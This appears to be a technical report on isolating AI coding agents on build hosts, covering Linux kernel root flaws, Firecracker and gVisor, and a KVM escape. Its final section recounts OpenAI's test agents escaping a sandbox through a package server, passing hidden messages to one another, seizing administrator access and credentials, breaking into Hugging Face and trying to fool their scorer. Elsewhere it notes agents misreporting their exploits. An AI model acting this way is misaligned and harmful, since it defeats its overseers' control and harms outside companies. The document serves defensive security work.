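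Working in place is sometimes worth the risk, but it wasn't in the case of Copy Fail. The developers who fixed the flaw went back to separate buffers after nine years. They noted that working in place had brought no benefit there, because the data came from two different places anyway.

Networking code is also unusually easy for ordinary users to reach. Any program can open a socket, and a program that creates a user namespace can configure a private network as if it were an administrator. Many protocols come as kernel modules, optional code that the kernel can load on demand. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Dirty Frag' (CVE-2026-43284)* warns administrators not to assume they are safe just because a module isn't loaded, since the kernel may load it later. A flaw in a protocol that nobody on the build team has heard of can therefore still let a test script become root.

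### OpenAI's search of the kernel

On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents, using an unreleased model for security work, searched the latest Linux kernel, proved which flaws they could exploit and wrote patches. "Scout" agents first picked out security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 2.8 million of the kernel's more than 40 million lines. "Analyst" agents read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

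Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Agents then developed exploits for the most promising flaws against machines running an ordinary desktop distribution with its standard protections on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports 1,169 working root exploits, which OpenAI grouped into 948 distinct flaws because some had the same cause. The work took 10 days, including the manual analysis.

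The count includes only flaws for which an exploit actually produced root, so it is hard to dismiss. The agents' own reports were less reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that in 20 of those the agents had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. Those 20 exploits still matter to anyone defending a machine, because they also gave the agents root.

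| Search | API cost | Root flaws or exploits | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | $513,690 | 166 | $3,094 |
| October, unreleased model | $1,213,430 | 948 | $1,279 |
| Hardened test kernel | $32,936 | 21 | About $1,570 |

In October, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as in July and found 5.7 times as many flaws. The cost per flaw fell, although one would expect it to rise because developers had spent three months fixing the easy ones. The two runs differed in budget as well as model, so the figures don't show exactly how much the new model contributed. They also exclude the pay of the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch.

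The hardened kernel, which exposes less code to ordinary users, was adapted from the one in kernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for working attacks. OpenAI's agents produced 21 exploits for it in 112 hours, while kernelCTF had accepted 26 previously unknown ones from all participants in 2026. Hardening raised the cost of each exploit by less than a quarter. Exposing less code does leave fewer flaws to find, but these results are no evidence that it stops attackers from exploiting the rest.

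#### Patches and the warning about unpatched accounts

The agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes how OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to follow the style of nearby code, run checks and look for variants of the same mistake. The instruction to look for variants might have prevented Fragnesia. People then reviewed the patches before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

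Other people had already found many of the same flaws. By the end of the 10 days, outside contributors had fixed 61 in the main kernel and prepared patches for 43, and another 299 were under public discussion. Together these made up 403 of the 948 flaws, or more than two fifths. This overlap matters more for a build host than the total does, because it means that different groups with similar tools find the same flaws at about the same time, and some of those groups will be attackers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel versions, had described a similar pattern in May, when he was getting duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it took to merge a fix.

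Hundreds of flaws were public before they had a finished fix. On 26 October, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported six more public flaws, one of which had a working root exploit and no merged fix. By early November, OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and it is passing on the rest through partners. The main constraint is now the maintainers' time. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Patch the Planet*, which introduced the partner program, and promises that security engineers will check findings before maintainers see them.

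OpenAI advises others to treat a low-privileged account on a system without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". An agent's shell commands run under such an account, and so does every install script they trigger.

If anything, the warning is too narrow. OpenAI ran its October search against the latest kernel, so a machine with every available patch still had most of those 948 flaws. Patching removes the flaws that attackers can look up, which are by far the easiest to use. A build host needs a second barrier against the rest. OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as Firecracker, which gives each run its own kernel, and gVisor, which handles most system calls outside the host kernel. OpenAI also found flaws in gVisor in its tests.

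### What each defense costs

Patching the kernel and rebooting fully repairs a known flaw. A new kernel package has no effect until the machine boots from it, so an inventory of installed packages can show a fleet as fixed when half of it is still running the old kernel. Administrators should check the running version instead. Rebooting interrupts work, but it is less disruptive on build hosts than on most servers because an administrator can stop sending jobs to one machine, let its current builds finish, reboot it and move on to the next.

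**Live patching** replaces the faulty function in the running kernel. SANS Internet Storm Center pointed to KernelCare's live patches for Dirty Frag as an option where downtime is hard to schedule. *Rebootless Kernel Live Patching (kpatch) on OpenShift CoreOS* (wangzheng422, 2026) describes loading a live patch for Copy Fail on OpenShift machines and confirming with a test exploit that the patch worked. That patch had been made for a slightly different kernel build, which is acceptable in an experiment but poor practice across a fleet. A machine can't be live patched until someone has produced a patch for that flaw and that machine's kernel.

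A live patch can also leave earlier damage in place. According to Patch Day Alert's *Fragnesia is the patch you already deployed, bypassed*, a program that an attacker has altered in the page cache stays altered until the administrator clears the cache or reboots. A tool that checks files on disk won't detect the change, because the copy on disk is intact. If hostile code may have run before the patch, the administrator should at least reboot the host.

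**Short-lived hosts** remove the need to decide when to reboot. The team builds a fresh machine image every day with current packages, starts new build hosts from it and deletes the old ones. This takes some automation, and the first builds on each new host are slower because its caches are empty. The image has to be of the virtual or physical machine that runs the builds. Rebuilding a *container* image doesn't update the kernel, because container images don't include one.

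**Blocking kernel modules** works before any patch exists. For Dirty Frag, administrators could put three lines in a file under `/etc/modprobe.d/`:

```
install esp4 /bin/false
install esp6 /bin/false
install rxrpc /bin/false
```

These make any attempt to load the modules fail. The administrator must also unload any modules that are already running. Without the first two modules, IPsec and any VPN (a private link between networks) that relies on it stop working, and without the third, AFS stops working. A typical build host uses neither IPsec nor AFS, so most teams can block all three modules without losing anything they use.

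Ubuntu confirmed that the module block for Dirty Frag also protected against Fragnesia, and it later covered DirtyClone too. A team that applied the block on 8 May and left it in place was protected against all three flaws, two of which had not yet been announced on that date. SANS notes that administrators can remove such blocks after patching, but it is better to keep the blocks on a build host that doesn't need the modules.

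Blocking a module has no effect, however, if its code is built into the kernel, and the administrator gets no warning that the block has failed. Participants on the oss-sec mailing list pointed out that some common enterprise kernels have `algif_aead`, the module to block for Copy Fail, built in. Maruccia reports in *Newly disclosed "Dirty Frag" vulnerability left Linux exposed for nearly a decade* that kernel developers have proposed a "Killswitch" that would turn off individual faulty functions until a fix arrives.

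**Seccomp filters** can help where module blocking can't, because they work even when the vulnerable code is built into the kernel. A program that opens a socket passes the protocol family as a plain number, so a filter can block the family that leads to the encryption service Copy Fail exploits and still allow ordinary internet connections. Few programs use that service, apart from some tools for disk encryption and Wi-Fi. But a filter covers only the processes that start under it, so every sandbox on the host has to include one. Strict filters also cause confusing test failures, because a blocked call tends to look like a bug in the program.

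Bugcrowd suggests basing the speed of the response on exposure. For Copy Fail, it put shared build runners and sandboxes for AI-written code in the highest class. If untrusted code could reach the encryption service, Bugcrowd advised patching within 24 hours or blocking the service immediately. If a filter or module block was already in place, it considered the normal patch schedule good enough. That seems right for a single flaw with a known entry point, but it would be a risky general policy in a spring when a new entry point appeared every week.

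### The conflict over user namespaces

Limiting user namespaces is the most awkward defense, because the sandbox itself may need them. Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw works only for an attacker who can create a user namespace and hold administrator powers over its network. Ubuntu restricts this through AppArmor, a system of per-program rules. The restriction stopped the IPsec half of Dirty Frag but not the RxRPC half, which needs no namespace and uses a module that Ubuntu loads by default. RHEL 10.1 doesn't ship that module in its default build, so limiting user namespaces there would have been enough to stop Dirty Frag.

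Disabling user namespaces for all users blocks a class of kernel attacks, but it also breaks bubblewrap and rootless containers. Under Claude Code's default settings, commands then run without a sandbox, which leaves the host more exposed than before.

Replacing rootless containers with a Docker daemon that runs as root isn't a good solution either. It removes the need for user namespaces but brings back a control socket that effectively gives root access to anyone who can use it.

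As a decent compromise for ordinary commands, an administrator can use an AppArmor rule to let bubblewrap create a user namespace, and then forbid new ones inside the sandbox. Bubblewrap needs administrator powers inside its namespace only during setup, and by default it drops them before it starts the command. The command can regain such powers only by creating another user namespace.

Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option stops sandboxed programs from creating user namespaces, and recent versions of Landlock can also restrict the creation of namespaces. A seccomp filter can do this too, but it has to block `clone3`, the newer system call for starting processes, entirely. This is because `clone3` passes its options behind a pointer that the filter can't follow. Programs then usually fall back on the older `clone` call.

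The compromise fails when the build itself has to create containers, for example to package an application as a container image without root. Such a build needs user namespaces inside the sandbox, and any rule that lets the build create them also lets a malicious test create them. Each such job belongs on a separate machine or in a virtual machine, where a kernel flaw exposes only that job.

### Counting the exposed runs

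The number of agent runs exposed to a kernel flaw after its public fix is the number of days until the host reboots into the patched kernel, multiplied by the number of runs per day. A fix can appear at any point in the patch cycle, so on average the host waits half a cycle for it. A build host that handles 200 agent runs a day therefore averages 100 exposed runs per fix for each day in its patch cycle.

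| | Monthly patching | Daily rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 15 days | Half a day |
| Runs exposed on average | 3,000 | 100 |
| Longest wait | 30 days | 1 day |
| Runs exposed at worst | 6,000 | 200 |

Monthly patching can realistically leave a host vulnerable for almost a month. Ubuntu released its first DirtyClone updates on 2 June, so a host that patches on the first of each month missed them by a day and ran without them for 29 days, or 5,800 runs. Even an agency that took all the time CISA allowed to patch Copy Fail, from 1 to 15 May, would have done 2,800 runs on a vulnerable host of this size.

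Most runs are harmless, so estimating the risk also requires a guess about how often one isn't. Suppose one run in 10,000 executes code that can exploit the flaw. The chance of at least one such run is then about 26% over 3,000 runs and 1% over 100 runs. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the true rate probably jumps when a popular package is compromised, but the ratio between the two schedules' risks stays roughly the same as long as the risks are small.

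Daily rebuilding has less of an advantage if exposure is counted from the day the flaw becomes public, since a new image can't contain a fix that the distributor hasn't released. CVE-2026-53362 became public on 1 July. Red Hat had only begun releasing fixes by 6 July and had finished by 14 July. If the fix for a particular host came on 14 July, a daily rebuild would have left it exposed for up to 14 days, or 2,800 runs. A host that patched on 1 August would have been exposed for 31 days, or 6,200 runs. Daily rebuilding's advantage therefore falls from a factor of 30 to a little over two. Only module blocks, filters or a separate kernel can shorten the exposure before a fix is released.

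The calculation also leaves out effects that may outlast an exposed run on a long-lived host. An attacker who becomes root in the first week can install malware that survives the patch and the reboot, then tamper with every later build. Rebuilding the host daily from a clean image removes the malware, but the attacker keeps any credentials already stolen.

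## How Firecracker gives each run its own kernel

A microVM can provide the second barrier a build host needs against kernel flaws. It is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker is an open-source program for running microVMs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, and released it in 2018.

Lambda had used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, and virtual machines to separate customers. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that AWS was unhappy with this because a container is only as safe as the list of system calls it blocks, and every blocked call may break somebody's software. AWS has held to that view, and its bulletin on flaws in a common container tool, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), states that the company does not consider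 containers a security boundary.

### From the guest to the host

Firecracker relies on virtualization features in the processor and on KVM, the part of Linux that lets programs use them. For each run, the host starts one Firecracker process and specifies which kernel to boot, how much memory to provide and which file to use as the disk. Build commands run directly on the processor, and their system calls go to the kernel inside the virtual machine, called the guest kernel.

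When the guest needs something from outside, such as a block of data from its disk, the processor pauses it and returns control to KVM on the host. KVM passes requests for virtual devices to Firecracker, which handles them using ordinary system calls to the host kernel and then resumes the guest. At the end of the run, the host kills the Firecracker process, which also stops the guest kernel.

Copy Fail and Dirty Frag are much less useful to an attacker inside a microVM. They alter the guest's own cached copy of a file and give the attacker root in the guest, which holds only that one run.

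The host's safety depends on KVM, Firecracker and the parts of the host kernel that Firecracker uses. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the general-purpose program usually paired with KVM. QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker then offered only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Every virtual device is code that processes input from the guest, so offering fewer devices leaves fewer places for bugs.

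The list of devices has grown since then. The release notes *github firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.14.0*, from December 2025, list one new device that presents storage to the guest as memory and another that adds memory to a running guest. Firecracker also gained support for PCI, a standard way of attaching devices that the 2020 design deliberately left out. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a flaw in the PCI support meant that root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process and possibly run code on the host. Upgrading Firecracker fixes the flaw. Operators can still attach few devices, because a microVM needs only a kernel and a disk to start.

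### The jailer

A guest that takes over the Firecracker process can do whatever that process is allowed to do on the host. A companion program called the jailer keeps those permissions to a minimum. It gives Firecracker a file tree containing little more than the program itself and the files for one microVM. It also puts Firecracker in separate process and network namespaces, removes its root privileges and applies a seccomp filter.

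Containers use the same Linux features as the jailer, but the jailer can apply them much more tightly because it confines a single program whose needs the developers know. Its filter allowed 24 system calls in 2020, while Agache and colleagues cite a count of 224 for what a typical Ubuntu installation needs. A filter around a build has to allow the system calls of any tool the project might use.

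AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defense but reports a flaw in it that could lead to overwritten files on the host. Operators also have to remember to use the jailer, since Firecracker will start without it.

### Start time and memory

In the 2020 tests that people still usually quote, Firecracker with a minimal guest kernel reached application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory per microVM, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. The guest kernel affected startup time more than the choice between Firecracker and QEMU did, because Ubuntu's standard kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds to start.

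More recently, Brooker (2025), an AWS engineer who worked on Firecracker, estimated that a microVM with Linux, a PostgreSQL database and monitoring programs takes a couple of hundred milliseconds to start. AWS's DSQL database service starts them faster by using Firecracker to save a snapshot of the memory and processor state of a machine that has already started, then restore copies of it on demand. A build team could take a snapshot of a machine with its compilers and common packages loaded, but it should do so before any credentials or private code enter the machine, because every copy would inherit them. The team would also need a new snapshot whenever the guest kernel or the tools change.

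Start time hardly matters on a build host. At 125 milliseconds each, starting the 200 daily runs in the earlier example would take 25 seconds a day. With Ubuntu's kernel, it would still take less than four minutes. There is therefore little reason to reuse a microVM for the next run. Lambda reuses them for up to 12 hours, but only for the same customer's function.

In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The developers expected to fix this, but a team whose builds handle thousands of small files should time those builds on a current version before moving everything to Firecracker.

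### How gVisor and ordinary containers compare

Google's gVisor puts a separate program between the build and the host kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, using its own implementation of Linux's functions, and makes a smaller set of calls to the host kernel when it needs real files or memory. The build usually can't exploit a flaw in the host kernel's version of a rarely used function, because gVisor never calls it. Builds run more slowly because each intercepted call takes longer, and compatibility is limited because gVisor doesn't reproduce all of Linux's behavior.

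| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the build's system calls | Host kernel | A separate program on the host | Guest kernel |
| Contact with the host kernel | Direct | Through the calls gVisor makes | Through KVM and Firecracker's devices |
| Start | Very fast | Close to a container | 125 ms or more |
| Running speed | Full | Slower with many system calls | Near full for computing, slower for disk and network in 2020 |
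| Builds that need containers | Need extra privileges on the host | Need extra settings, and some tools may fail | Work with a suitable guest kernel |
| Processor virtualization | Not needed | Optional | Required |

Containers also depend heavily on their settings. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, found that badly configured containers failed to hold language models.

Firecracker's biggest practical advantage on a build host is that a run can create its own containers. Docker's daemon can run as root inside the guest, and control of its socket then gives an agent root only in the guest. Docker's own microVM product uses the same arrangement. Firecracker also removes the conflict over user namespaces, because the guest can allow them without exposing the host kernel to them. But the team has to build a guest kernel with the features Docker needs, since the minimal one leaves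 out nearly everything optional. Agache and colleagues found no Linux software that failed in a microVM, other than programs that need particular hardware.

The choice between Firecracker and gVisor often depends on the last row of the table. Firecracker works readily on a physical server, but many build hosts are rented virtual machines. These can run Firecracker only if the provider has turned on nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. Where that isn't available, gVisor is easier to use.

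Nested virtualization adds its own risk. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes a KVM flaw that let root in a guest read and write the host's memory. In a test at the hosting company DigitalOcean, researchers read about 127 GB of it. The flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualization on, so turning that feature off prevents the attack even without a patch. New kernels fixed the flaw on 17 November 2026, but Ubuntu was still preparing its fix on 25 November, so affected Ubuntu hosts had to rely on that workaround. Building containers inside a microVM doesn't require nested virtualization, so a team with its own physical servers can usually leave it off.

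### What the guest still shares

The source code has to get into the microVM and the finished change has to get out. Many virtual machine products use a shared folder for this, which is convenient but lets the guest write files that programs on the host may later run. It also lets the guest send requests to the host's large, complex file system code. Firecracker's developers removed support for shared folders for that reason. Instead, the guest gets a virtual disk that the host handles as a series of blocks, and the guest kernel manages the files on it.

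An operator can lose this benefit by mounting the guest's disk on the host to collect the results, because the host kernel then has to interpret a file system that hostile code may have written. It is safer for the guest to send its change as a patch over a narrow connection, or for a second microVM to read the disk.

Guests on the same server also share the processor and its caches, and a program can sometimes infer another's data from small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues list countermeasures, such as stopping each processor core from running two threads at once, and accept that less demanding users may skip some of them. Skipping some for better performance is probably reasonable for a team running only its own projects, but not for a service that builds strangers' code.

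The network connection turned out to matter most in 2026. Firecracker normally connects a guest's network card to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host, so every packet the guest sends goes through the host kernel's networking code.

### PwnEscape

In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in rewards to people who could break out of its sandboxes. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, each sandbox runs the customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM on a physical server rented from AWS, and a firewall on the host checks outgoing connections.

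Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a way past this isolation. The flaw, PwnEscape, became public in mid-October and is in how the host kernel handles network packets, not in Firecracker or KVM. A guest can leave the host to calculate a packet's checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, and specify where the result belongs. The host kernel accepted positions inside the packet's header, which it had already checked, and kept trusting the header after the guest's instruction had changed it. This let the guest read host memory that didn't belong to the packet. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* dates the mistake to 2008.

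The fix makes the kernel drop packets whose notes point into the header. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that developers accepted the fix on 8 October and merged it into the main kernel on 14 October. Updating the guest kernel or Firecracker doesn't fix the flaw, because the faulty code runs on the host. AWS listed host kernels from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected in a 15 October bulletin quoted by iTnews. It required no action from customers of Lambda, Fargate (its container service) or EC2 (its server rental service). Anyone running their own KVM host with this kind of network device had to patch the host kernel and reboot.

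By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels and Red Hat had covered some products, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs. Debian's fixed versions are 6.1.190-1 for release 12 and 6.12.113-1 for release 13, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. An Ubuntu host therefore stayed exposed for more than two weeks after the fix was public. In the meantime, the hosting company Hetzner used a filter in the host kernel, which blocks the attack but doesn't repair the flaw. A build that can work offline can avoid the attack more simply by running in a microVM without a network card, which can't send packets. More fixes may follow, because the developer of the patch described it as an extra safeguard and plans a fuller check of what guests attach to their packets.

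In his published demonstration, Yibelo escaped from a guest and ran code as root on the host, but he had started Firecracker directly as root, without the jailer. With the jailer, the code he ran inside the Firecracker process would have had no administrator powers and access to very few system calls. The demonstration therefore doesn't prove that the same attack would compromise a properly configured host.

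The jailer doesn't inspect packets, so it doesn't stop the memory leak, which Vercel confirmed worked on its production servers. Leaked memory may contain another run's secrets. The researchers also made small, controlled changes to the host kernel's memory in their lab. The host kernel enforces every restriction the jailer sets, so an attacker who can change the right part of its memory might remove those restrictions. Nobody had reported a real attack by the time these accounts appeared.

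The kernel's security team rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The higher score is the better one for a build team to use, because the team will often give the agent root in the guest on purpose. Where it doesn't, the agent may still gain root through a flaw in the guest kernel.

### Are virtual machines enough?

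There were other virtual machine escapes in 2026 besides PwnEscape. Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag, won $250,000 from Google for another KVM flaw, Januscape, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. In August, the security firm Trail of Bits found that an ordinary virtual machine did not contain a model trained for cybersecurity work. Finding such flaws can be cheap, as Yibelo's team spent less than $700 on model access. That figure isn't comparable to the $1,279 OpenAI paid per root flaw, because OpenAI's average includes its failed attempts, while the $700 leaves out everyone who entered Vercel's contest and found nothing.

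The case for virtual machines is that they leave untrusted code less to attack. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published since the start of 2026, many of them surely minor, and reports that experts recommend microVMs for untrusted work. Known escapes from KVM guests are few compared with that total or with OpenAI's 948 proven routes to root. Part of the difference may come from where people have looked. A search as large as OpenAI's of the code a guest can reach might find many more escapes.

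Agache and colleagues also drew confidence from research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in heavily used code, which mostly overlaps with the code that programs like Firecracker depend on. PwnEscape weakens this argument. Linux hosts had run the faulty code on guests' traffic for years without exposing the mistake, because only a hostile guest would send the packet that triggers it. AI models that search persistently are now good at finding bugs that ordinary use doesn't trigger.

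Even so, the case for a separate kernel is stronger for most build hosts. It adds about a second to each run and makes nearly all the known root flaws useless against the host. Critics are right that it can't be the only barrier where an escape would be a disaster, so the machine that signs releases shouldn't also run agents' microVMs, and the host should hold no credentials worth stealing. A team that doesn't want to patch hosts can rent the isolation, for example from AWS, which added microVMs for isolated sandboxes to Lambda in June 2026. In either case, a separate kernel doesn't stop an agent from getting out through a connection that the operator has approved.

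## How agents got out through OpenAI's package server in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a sandbox with no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through the server that supplied their software packages, the only outside service the sandbox let them contact. Many build hosts rely on the same kind of server.

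### The environment as designed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a shell, Python and tools for installing packages, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. The containers could not directly reach the internet, including public package registries. They got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory served as a package mirror, fetching packages from the public registries and keeping copies. Some other workloads could also read websites through a separate web cache, under rules that varied by workload.

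OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran them without its production safeguards, which include classifiers that block hacking requests, the usual system prompts, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) points out that nothing then discouraged the models from trying to break out. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding program could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

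The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's coding agent would behave this way. But the earliest attempt that OpenAI describes in detail came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, not from a hacking test. The task linked to Google Drive files that the agent couldn't open, so the agent tried to get them through Artifactory. This training run also lacked the production safeguards, but coding agents often run into blocked downloads.

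### From May to 21 July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The agent with the spreadsheet fails to reach the internet but leaves a file on Artifactory |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on the server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of Artifactory |
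| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
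| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it shuts the tests down |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and gained root on at least one production machine. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and copies of four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

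Most of the trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents launched, roughly 1,200 were on the July board. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work.

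### One login for many runs

Agents logged in to Artifactory to download packages, and OpenAI gave many runs the same login. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) points out that the server therefore treated these runs as a single workload, no matter how well their containers isolated them. On 26 June, agents used a flaw in the server to give this ordinary login administrator access.

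A least-privilege design would give each run its own login, which could only download the packages its project needs and would expire when the run ended. This would have limited the incident but not stopped it, because the same flaw would presumably have worked with a run's own login too. OpenAI in effect tried a version of this when it removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

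Giving each run separate credentials mostly helps the people who respond to an incident. Staff can see in the server's log which run wrote which file, and can cut off one run while the others continue. On 5 July, OpenAI had to take the whole server offline.

Credentials also help only if the server requires them. On 9 July, the rebuilt server issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in. The agents tried and failed to use these tokens to gain administrator rights. There was still no reason to issue such tokens to anonymous users, and no run lasts long enough to need a token valid for a year.

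### Write access to a server that runs only had to read

A run that installs packages needs to download them but doesn't need to upload anything. Publishing a package is a separate job that should have its own credential. The shared login let agents write files to Artifactory, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to create the first message board. After the rebuild, agents could still create folders on the server without logging in, and they put their messages in the folder names.

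If Artifactory had blocked every write, the agents would not have had these message boards. An agent might still have reached the internet on its own, because the route out depended on the server's ability to fetch things. But OpenAI says the first success, on 26 May, relied partly on what agents had read on the board. Wijk and colleagues judge that the July agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A read-only server might well have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, though probably not every escape to the internet.

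A caching server is harder to make read-only than its permission settings suggest. When a run asks for a package that the server doesn't have, the server fetches and stores it, so even a download can change what other runs see. Wijk and colleagues report that agents discovered one another partly by noticing which packages others had fetched. OpenAI also found that, during training, agents passed messages by putting text in web addresses that a shared page recorded. Closing the package-cache channel requires that the server's contents not depend on what the runs request.

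Shared storage also let agents in one run use access gained in an earlier one. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens. Six days later, a different model in a separate test found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to gain administrator access again. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes from this that even a leftover upload credential can become a shared memory for agents.

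### The server's own connections and powers

Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages. Flaws in it let agents send requests through it to other addresses and receive the responses.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends limiting a package server's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. That would have blocked most of the sites the agents used, but it leaves a narrow opening, because public registries accept uploads from anyone with an account and these agents were good at finding other people's exposed logins. A stricter design gives the server no outgoing connections and has a separate machine bring the packages in. Of the changes considered here, only this one would have closed the exit the agents used, whatever flaws Artifactory had.

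If Artifactory had been closed to them, the agents would have kept looking for another exit. On 9 July, two agents independently gained root on the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second then tried to contact the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls refused the connection, so it went back to Artifactory and got out that way. The refusal is encouraging because it shows that a network limit enforced outside the machine held against an agent with full control of that machine.

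Artifactory also offered its administrative functions on the same network as its downloads. GitLab notes that a build client never needs to call a package server's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions, so an operator can block those calls. Blocking them would have stopped the takeover of 26 June, which used token renewal, but not the internet access a month earlier or the second takeover on 13 July, in which agents exploited the way the server processed packages.

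The systems around the package server also had too much access. On 19 July, agents used a known kernel flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers. The same day, they took cloud credentials from a compromised machine and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. No machine that serves packages should hold a credential that gives access to such a store of secrets.

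### Transitive access

OpenAI prohibited runs from contacting the internet, and its network controls blocked direct connections. The agents got out through transitive access, which is the access a program gains through a service it is allowed to contact.

An allowlist limits only the connections a run can open directly. If the run can make one of those machines act on its behalf, it can also reach whatever that machine can connect to, and so on through each further machine it can use this way. Everything it can reach, directly or through other machines, is its transitive access. GitLab says an allowlist therefore gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over". An ExploitGym run's allowlist had one entry, Artifactory, but Artifactory could connect to the whole internet, so a run that could make Artifactory act on its behalf could reach the whole internet too.

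A service may act on a run's behalf because of a flaw, as Artifactory did, or because that is its job, as with the web cache. The cache was meant for reading web pages, but on 26 May agents in an unrelated workload used it to send write requests to Hugging Face with logins they had found exposed online. They also set up a small relay there for further requests. OpenAI mentions no flaw in the cache that made this possible.

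Credentials also extend what an agent can reach. Once outside, the agents used exposed user accounts to get into Hugging Face's servers, then used the credentials on those servers to get into its private network and code. As before, each step gave them the access of whatever they had just taken over.

The operator therefore needs to know, for each service on a build host's egress allowlist, where it can connect, which other runs can write to it, and what credentials it holds. Code servers deserve particular suspicion because many can import a project from any web address or send notifications to one. A code server that does either for a run is a general-purpose exit, even if it sits inside the company's network.

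### The fixes of 5 and 6 July

OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, the day it discovered the takeover, and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions with the known flaw and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but a later one succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

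The repairs closed the route to administrator rights that responders had found, but the rebuilt server still had its internet connection and fetched things on request, so a different flaw was enough to misuse it again. It also still accepted some writes from anyone, so the message board came back the same day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand what the board meant. They thought the problem was a compromised server. Rebuilding it wiped the messages, but some of the agents that came back on 8 July used a model trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this sort of behavior, so part of the problem was in the model and remained after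 the rebuild.

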